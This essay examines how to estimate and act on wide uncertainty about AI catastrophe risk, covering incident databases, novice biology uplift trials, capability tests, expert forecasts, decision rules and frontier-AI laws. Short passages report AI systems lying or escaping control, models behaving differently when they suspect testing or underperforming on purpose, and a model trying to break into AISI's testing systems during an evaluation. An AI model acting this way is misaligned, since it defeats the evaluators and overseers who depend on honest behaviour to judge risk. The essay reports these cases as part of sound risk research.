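*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or may have used AI, contained 289 cases by 17 November 2026. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. At that pace, 2026 will end with about 200 cases, two and a half times as many as 2025.

Extending this curve, as epidemiologists did with vCJD deaths, could mislead because the compilers count published reports, "which is not the same as what happened". A 2.5-fold rise in reports could mean 1.6 times as many attacks, each 1.6 times as likely to be noticed and reported. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. When independent observers rarely find the same cases, they have probably missed many others. But the overlap may also be small because security firms see little point in describing an attack that a rival has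 already covered.

How AI was used in the attacks may be more informative than the number of attacks. AI carried out part of the attack itself, instead of just assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. A general increase in reporting would not change that share. The share could still be misleading, because attacks that AI carries out are more newsworthy than phishing emails it helps to write.

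The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes these as reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. Chance alone would almost never double a count of that size, but a new model, a wave of press coverage or growing use of AI agents could. Each of these causes would have different implications for future harm.

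Definitions can matter even more. In September 2026, OpenAI spoke of dozens of incidents involving its AI agents. Days later, Axios put the number across AI companies at tens of thousands or more, most with no known real-world harm, as Marcus relays in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026). Counting more companies explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in what each source called an incident. The two figures are about three orders of magnitude apart, nearly as far as the ends of the range in the 2000 vCJD projections, even though both count events that had already happened.

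The AI Incident Database has recorded almost 1,700 incidents, covering harms of every kind. In one recent entry, a California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That harm is real, but a total that combines it with cyberattacks and chatbot errors is of very little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Better reporting of AI incidents would help narrow the estimates. Wheatley reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026) that OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against what people intended, along with six new examples. If companies shared one definition, graded incidents by severity and published how much people use each system, researchers could calculate the number of incidents per use. They could then tell whether AI systems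 were misbehaving more often or people were using them more.

### What quiet years can tell us

The AI harms that people fear most have not happened. How much that should reassure us depends on how many we would have expected to see by now.

Take two hypotheses about some kind of AI disaster, equally likely at the start. Under the first we expect one event a year, and under the second 0.01, or one a century. If events are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^−n, where n is the number we expect. For three years this is e^−3, or 5%, under the first hypothesis and e^−0.03, or 97%, under the second. After three quiet years, the probability of the first hypothesis is therefore:

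0.05 / (0.05 + 0.97) = about 5%

Suppose that few people use the dangerous kind of system at first, but use doubles every year. The first hypothesis predicts 0.1 events in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and the second hypothesis predicts a hundredth of those numbers. Even if the first hypothesis is true, we expect only 0.7 events in three years, and there is a 50% chance of none. If none occur, the first hypothesis therefore still has a probability of about 33%.

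| Quiet years so far | Probability of the first hypothesis, steady use | Probability of the first hypothesis, use doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 2 | 12% | 43% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% |

When use is doubling, the chance of an event in the coming year can rise even as the dangerous hypothesis becomes less likely. At the start, the chance of an event in the first year is about 5%. After three quiet years, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis has fallen to 33%, but the expected number of events under it has risen to 0.8 for the fourth year, so the overall chance of an event that year is 19%.

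We would learn far more from one event than from none. If exactly one had happened in those three years, the probability of the first hypothesis would have risen to 98%. These figures assume that we would notice every event. If we missed half of them, three years of steady use with no observed events would leave the probability of the first hypothesis at 18%, not 5%.

We learn very little about rarer disasters by waiting. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 1.5%, another puts it at 0.3%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. Ten years without an epidemic would only lower the probability that the first expert is right from 50% to 47%.

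### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure uplift without waiting for anyone to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the web, and about half could also use the leading AI models with safety filters switched off.

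Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison is weak evidence. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

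Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For anyone modelling AI misuse, the upper limit makes a tenfold effect on this factor very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. But it will hardly narrow the estimate of total harm if some other factor is more uncertain.

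The result may be partly due to participants using the wrong materials or method, though many people took it as a sign that written advice cannot replace practical skill. The distinction matters for predicting what newer models will do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks for a DNA-joining task. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI seemed to have asked for the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces as well as right ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original analysis.

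The 41% estimate is probably too high for the whole group, since people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been worse at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial could find much more uplift, but if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, better models may change little. The vCJD forecast similarly depended on how to interpret an ambiguous result, the first positive appendix in the surveys.

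*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, where practical skill does not matter. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where the two were compared. The AI systems often did even better by themselves, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. One uplift figure cannot represent both planning and laboratory work, so a model of harm needs a separate factor for each.

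The laboratory trial has other limits. METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that it tested only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. Trials in which expert teams try to design something new would be much harder to run. Participants also already had all the materials and equipment they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain.

METR recommends running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but the organisers now know how to run one. Repeating the same tasks regularly would provide the closest equivalent to the vCJD death count, because a rise in the success rate from one trial to the next would be much easier to interpret than a rise in incident reports. The first trial provided the baseline by showing how rarely novices succeed without AI.

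### Capability tests

Developers can run a capability test on every new model before release, which they can't do with an eight-week trial. Until recently, a low score was useful evidence of safety, because a model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to help a novice do what the experts could do. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR argues that benchmarks alone can therefore no longer rule out the risk. High scores don't prove danger either, since models that beat virologists on written tests did not measurably help novices finish the laboratory tasks.

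Newer tests are designed to resemble real work more closely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints revealed that they had the knowledge to do so. An expert could supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so a model may help experts more than its score suggests. The grading also depends on what the laboratory decided, so it may penalise a different but equally good experiment.

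In November 2026 OpenAI released a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Scores on the new test should be easier to relate to laboratory work, but they do not measure how much the model helps someone else.

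It is also increasingly unclear whether models behave normally during tests. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Some models now suspect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse in ordinary use, and one that deliberately performs badly will seem less capable than it is.

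A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 4% of tasks when it believes the situation is real and 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test runs, the measured rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

The 0.49% estimate is about an eighth of the real rate of 4%. Running the test a million more times would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

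Cheating can cause the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests, and treats the number of attempts caught as a lower bound on the true number. In one case, staff had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but it revealed something important about the model even though the test score was meaningless.

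### Deciding in advance what would change an estimate

After a surprising result, people on both sides of an argument can usually explain why it supports them. A conditional forecast makes this harder, because forecasters have to say beforehand what they will believe if they see a particular result.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, applied this method to epidemics. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

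| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought two safeguards would together remove about 90% of the added risk. One was closed models with protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety rules. The other was a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

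It seems odd that a written test should raise the estimated risk more (to 1.5%) than an actual ability to make the virus (to 1.25%). The difference is probably noise, and shows how rough these estimates are. But the study identified in advance a result that should raise the estimate fivefold.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts had followed their own forecasts, they would then have put the risk at about 1.5%.

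A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make this change. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the laboratory trial's results came out. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, and stronger safeguards may have offset some of the risk. Forecasters may also have considered the test less significant once AI had passed it.

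The laboratory trial also surprised participants in the later survey, whose median predictions were that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. The median risk estimate would be 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if half did. Participants expected success rates of only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

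Even a tenfold rise in novices' success would raise the median estimate only about fourfold. Before the trial, the middle half of participants' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. No single trial is likely to close a gap that wide. The estimates moved much closer together in the follow-up survey, but by then participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have been following the group instead of the evidence.

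A forecaster's conditional estimates also have to be consistent with their overall estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing a test, and puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes. Their estimate if AI fails must then be about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is about 0.3%. A forecaster who would raise their estimate after a pass but not lower it after a failure is being inconsistent.

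A model can also connect test results with risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A yearly death count would usually be zero, because almost every year would pass without such an epidemic. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar medians, but with high uncertainty.

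### Forecasts that resolve

Forecasts about AI progress can be checked within months, which makes them a quick test of the forecasters. In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

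In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones.

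Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were close to the results, and almost exactly right for FrontierMath. The main exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI uses in its models to estimate damage from cyberattacks.

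Forecasters who are right about AI progress may still be wrong about harm. Todd points out that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. So even with accurate forecasts of what AI systems can do, people can misjudge the effects in the world. The amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well others defend against it.

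Superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI progress but better on the laboratory trial, where they predicted that 16% of people with AI would succeed and virologists predicted 40%. They may expect AI to change less than other people do, which would explain both results.

Accurate forecasts of AI progress can still narrow the range a little, since the LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI improves. Forecasts of harm resolve much more slowly, and not always clearly. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether human bioengineering will cause a major biological event before 2030. The organisers expect that the evidence about an outbreak's origin may not be conclusive, so they will accept a finding from reputable sources that bioengineering was highly likely to be the cause.

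## Should policy rest on estimates this wide?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe still differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and some critics conclude that governments should ignore them. Ignoring the estimates would often change little when a precaution is cheap, because the same choice is right across most of the range. The right choice about an expensive precaution depends on the disputed probability, and no decision rule removes that dependence.

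### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody can justify a specific estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates as research, or to companies using them. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. If it bans the open release of AI models, for instance, people who would have used those models lose access to them, and "forecasters put the risk at 10%" is a poor explanation unless the forecasters can explain how they arrived at that number.

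A risk estimate could be based on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are no help with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

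A good theory could make up for the lack of cases, as it does for asteroids. No one has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and politics.

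That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record cannot show skill at forecasting very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the first would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

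Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, and only the thousand or so about events below 1% would make any difference. A simpler check is to see whether any of the predicted events happen. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none happens. So we can catch people who overestimate rare events if we have hundreds of rare events to ask them about. We have no comparable set of events for AI extinction, so the objection still holds there.

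Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection bias makes the published estimates too high. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation, mainly because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions.

Plentiful data may not help much either. The blogger titotal gives terrorism as an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers have compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent that sets the curve's slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, a difference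 that changes the estimate by a factor of more than 10 billion when extrapolated across seven orders of magnitude.

Some of titotal's other reasons concern how people think, which can make their estimates too high or too low. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, to avoid sounding overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Breaking a forecast into steps can make the estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. But a candidate who has survived several stages probably has a better than 50% chance of surviving the next. titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain they are more likely to confuse people than inform them.

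The danger grows when a government multiplies such a probability by the harm. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability above zero seems to justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

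### Replies to the critics

A reader commenting under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader is right that ignorance supports neither side. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions would decide the question against restrictions, but that is a judgement about which mistake is worse. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe have an obvious reason to reject it.

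Another reply is that a government can't really avoid using a probability. If it rejects a precaution because of its cost, it is acting as if the risk were below some level, whether or not anyone calculates that level. titotal summarises a related argument by the blogger Scott Alexander. Most people don't know the population of Tanzania, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and making an estimate uses that knowledge. This is a good argument for writing the number down, where others can challenge it, but it doesn't make the number accurate. titotal advises keeping track of which results come from data and which from made-up inputs.

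Researchers can also break some risks into parts and check each one separately. In the 2025 laboratory trial, far fewer novices succeeded with AI than forecasters had expected. That result corrected one input to models of biological misuse without requiring agreement on the total risk. But no comparable experiment can yet show whether future AI systems would try to escape human control, so this reply works better for misuse than for loss of control.

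A second commenter raises a problem that none of these replies addresses. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. Scientists can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. The 2025 Delphi panel partly addressed this by asking for estimates with and without new precautions, but each expert still had to guess what companies would do without them.

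Several of these objections are much weaker for smaller harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

| Objection | Extinction from AI | Smaller harms |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable past cases | Applies | Weak for fraud, stronger for engineered epidemics |
| No reliable theory | Applies | Applies in part, since experiments can measure some steps |
| No way to test forecasting skill | Applies | Applies only to rare events |
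| Answers depend on wording and anchors | Applies | Applies where data are scarce |
| Errors multiply across steps | Applies | Applies |
| No baseline without precautions | Applies | Applies |
| Enormous stakes swamp the probability | Applies | Does not apply |

The critics therefore have a strong case against using a single extinction probability to justify a costly restriction, but a much weaker one against estimating next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud, although compounding errors can ruin that estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but warn that milestones such as exam scores are weak evidence of real-world effects.

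### Choosing without an agreed probability

Suppose that some use of AI will do harm of 1, 100 or 10,000 if nobody acts, measured in deaths or in millions of dollars, and that experts cannot agree on how likely each figure is. A safeguard would prevent 90% of the harm, whatever its size, but would itself cause a loss of 20 in the same unit.

| | Low harm | Middle harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
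| Total if nobody acts | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total with the safeguard | 20.1 | 30 | 1,020 |
| Regret from not acting | 0 | 70 | 8,980 |
| Regret from the safeguard | 19.1 | 0 | 0 |

*Expected value* is the standard rule. We multiply each total by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest sum. This seems to require the very probabilities that are in dispute, but we can turn the calculation round and ask how likely the high harm must be for the safeguard to pay for itself. Call that probability p, and assume, unfavourably to the safeguard, that the harm is otherwise low:

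p × 9,000 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 20

This gives a threshold of p = 0.2%. People who think the true figure is 1% and people who think it is 20% should both buy the safeguard, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. An estimate of 0.12%, the sceptics' final median in the eight-week debate of 2023, is just below the threshold. But someone with that estimate should still buy the safeguard if the middle harm has a chance of 10% or more.

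*Minimax regret* needs no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The regret of an option is the difference between its total and the best total available in the same state of the world, as in the last two rows of the table. We find each option's largest regret and choose the option with the smallest one. The largest regret is about 19 for the safeguard and 8,980 for doing nothing, so we choose the safeguard.

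*Robust decision making* is a procedure for problems with far more than three possible states. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, researchers at RAND, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a candidate policy against a very large number of combinations of assumptions and look for those in which it does badly. Then they change the policy to fix those weaknesses and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The British programme to clean surgical instruments better rested on similar reasoning, since it cut infections from surgery whether vCJD was rare or common.

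In our example, such an analysis would also vary how well the safeguard works. If it prevents only 10% of the harm, the probability of the high harm must reach 2% before the safeguard is worth its cost. If it prevents 1%, the probability must reach 20%. Doubt about effectiveness can therefore matter as much as doubt about the risk. A measure might also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on AI development would. If a measure costs 20 and makes the harm 10% worse, a higher chance of catastrophe is a reason to reject it. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about what the measure would do.

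*Precaution* is less exact. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. They therefore can't justify doing nothing until experts agree, but they still have to compare costs and benefits to decide which measures are cost-effective. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. These are hard to apply when the precaution has risks of its own, as disposable instruments did in tonsil surgery.

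Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This is a stricter test than robust decision making. Our safeguard would fail it, because in the low-harm state it costs 20 and prevents only 0.9. Most insurance would fail it too. The rule makes sense for choosing the first measures to adopt, since nobody has to accept a disputed estimate to support them. But if it limited what a government may do, it would rule out any precaution that is worth its cost only in a disaster.

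### When the safeguard costs more

The agreement in the example depends on the safeguard being cheap. Here is what happens as its cost rises while everything else stays the same.

| Cost of safeguard | Probability of high harm needed to justify it | Largest regret with safeguard | Largest regret from not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | 8,980 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 199 | 8,800 |
| 900 | 10% | 899 | 8,100 |
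| 2,000 | 22% | 1,999 | 7,000 |
| 5,000 | 56% | 4,999 | 4,000 |

If the safeguard costs 200, the probability needed to justify buying it lies between the median LEAP expert's estimates for a catastrophe by 2050, which are 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If it costs 900, someone who puts the probability of the high harm at 20% should buy it and someone who puts it at 1% should not. To agree, they need evidence about the probability or a cheaper safeguard, because more careful arithmetic can't reconcile them.

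At these prices we can still decide by minimax regret, which favours the safeguard up to a cost of about 4,500. We would get the same limit from expected value if we thought the low and high harms equally likely. So using minimax regret still amounts to assuming a probability, in this example a 50% chance of the high harm, which is far higher than most experts would accept for a catastrophe.

Minimax regret also depends heavily on which states we put in the table. If someone adds a fourth state with a harm of 1 million, the rule supports paying up to about 450,000 for the same safeguard, however unlikely that state is. The upper end of a range is often its least reliable part. The upper estimate for vCJD fell from about 140,000 to 540 in three years, and a government that followed minimax regret would have changed its mind about expensive measures as the estimate fell.

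It may be better to delay the decision on an expensive safeguard until a test gives more information. Suppose a test costs 10 and always reveals which state we are in, and we pay 900 for the safeguard only if the harm will be high. The totals for the three states are then 11, 110 and 1,910, each only 10 more than the better of acting at once and never acting. This plan has a lower expected total than doing nothing if the probability of high harm is above about 0.12%.

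This plan can go wrong in two ways. A real test may miss the danger, as AI capability tests can when a model performs badly on purpose. If the test misses the high harm half the time, the average total in that state rises to 5,960, and the largest regret from paying 900 at the outset is much smaller than the plan's. The warning may also come too late, as it did with vCJD, where the first cases appeared only after people had eaten most of the infected beef.

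### Where current rules put their numbers

Lawmakers have mostly chosen this kind of plan for the most capable AI models. They require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how to respond if they find any, but they don't specify a probability of disaster.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the earliest of three similar state laws. It defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

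The LEAP panel estimated a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050. It used a threshold of 50 deaths, as California's law does, but it was not estimating the risk that the law defines. The panel's alternative threshold was $100 billion, a hundred times California's, and the panel did not limit the cause to the three on California's list.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define either word as a percentage. A developer that thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an incident has to decide for itself whether that is material. The law uses precise numbers for things that someone can check. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state department must review each year whether these definitions still fit the technology.

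Developers above the revenue limit must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches one, but the company chooses the thresholds. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that lawmakers have not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

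New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, with some key definitions matched to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical in all three states. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its thresholds, but not whether the thresholds were strict enough.

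In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency also suits evidence this uncertain. Publishing a framework burdens developers much less than stopping a release, so requiring it takes much less agreement about the risk.

The European Union asks for more in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict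 their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Companies that follow the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words. The code's examples include a rating of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" and "high" impact, as well as percentages paired with damage in euros. So a company can meet the requirement without giving a number that later events could contradict.

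The decision to release a model depends mainly on measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which must be higher than the model has reached. The company has to add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it beforehand, so they can't relax it when a release is near. Companies must also tell regulators what foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for going ahead.

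Samwald and colleagues do ask for one kind of forecast. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Narayanan and Kapoor accept milestone forecasts like these, and regulators will be able to check their accuracy within a few years. For risks that science cannot yet fully assess, the code appeals to the precautionary principle.

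Capability tiers are practical because a developer can test for them, but someone still has to make the disputed judgement of how dangerous a model is once it reaches a given tier. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes an alternative in which regulators or companies would sort systems by the harm they expect them to cause and attach set precautions to each level. That would make the judgement explicit, but with today's estimates two experts could place the same system several levels apart. A company that instead requires strong safeguards once its model can help novices make a virus has already judged that an attack would then be likely enough to justify the cost of those safeguards. It can calculate the lowest probability that would support this choice, as in the example above, and publish it next to the tier.

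## How should a wide range be put to a policymaker?

A wide range is most useful to a policymaker when it is given in numbers, with a central estimate, a clear definition of the harm and a note of which decisions depend on the range. In experiments, people trusted a number almost as much with a range around it as without one, but trusted it less when it came with only a vague caveat. Nearly all participants were members of the public, not officials, and the ranges were far narrower than those for vCJD or AI.

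### Does a range cost trust?

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people in Britain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a note that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

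| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Across the first four experiments together, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The pattern was similar for immigration figures, whether people had positive or negative views of immigration. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range made no measurable difference to their trust. Neither ranges nor caveats ever increased trust, so officials shouldn't expect openness about uncertainty to increase it.

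People trusted a number less when they saw a range without a central estimate, so van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving both the estimate and the range. Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers also did not notice any uncertainty.

When researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of the number's uncertainty barely changed, perhaps because they didn't know what width to expect. Someone who reports a range of 63 to 136,000 should therefore point out that the top is about 2,000 times the bottom.

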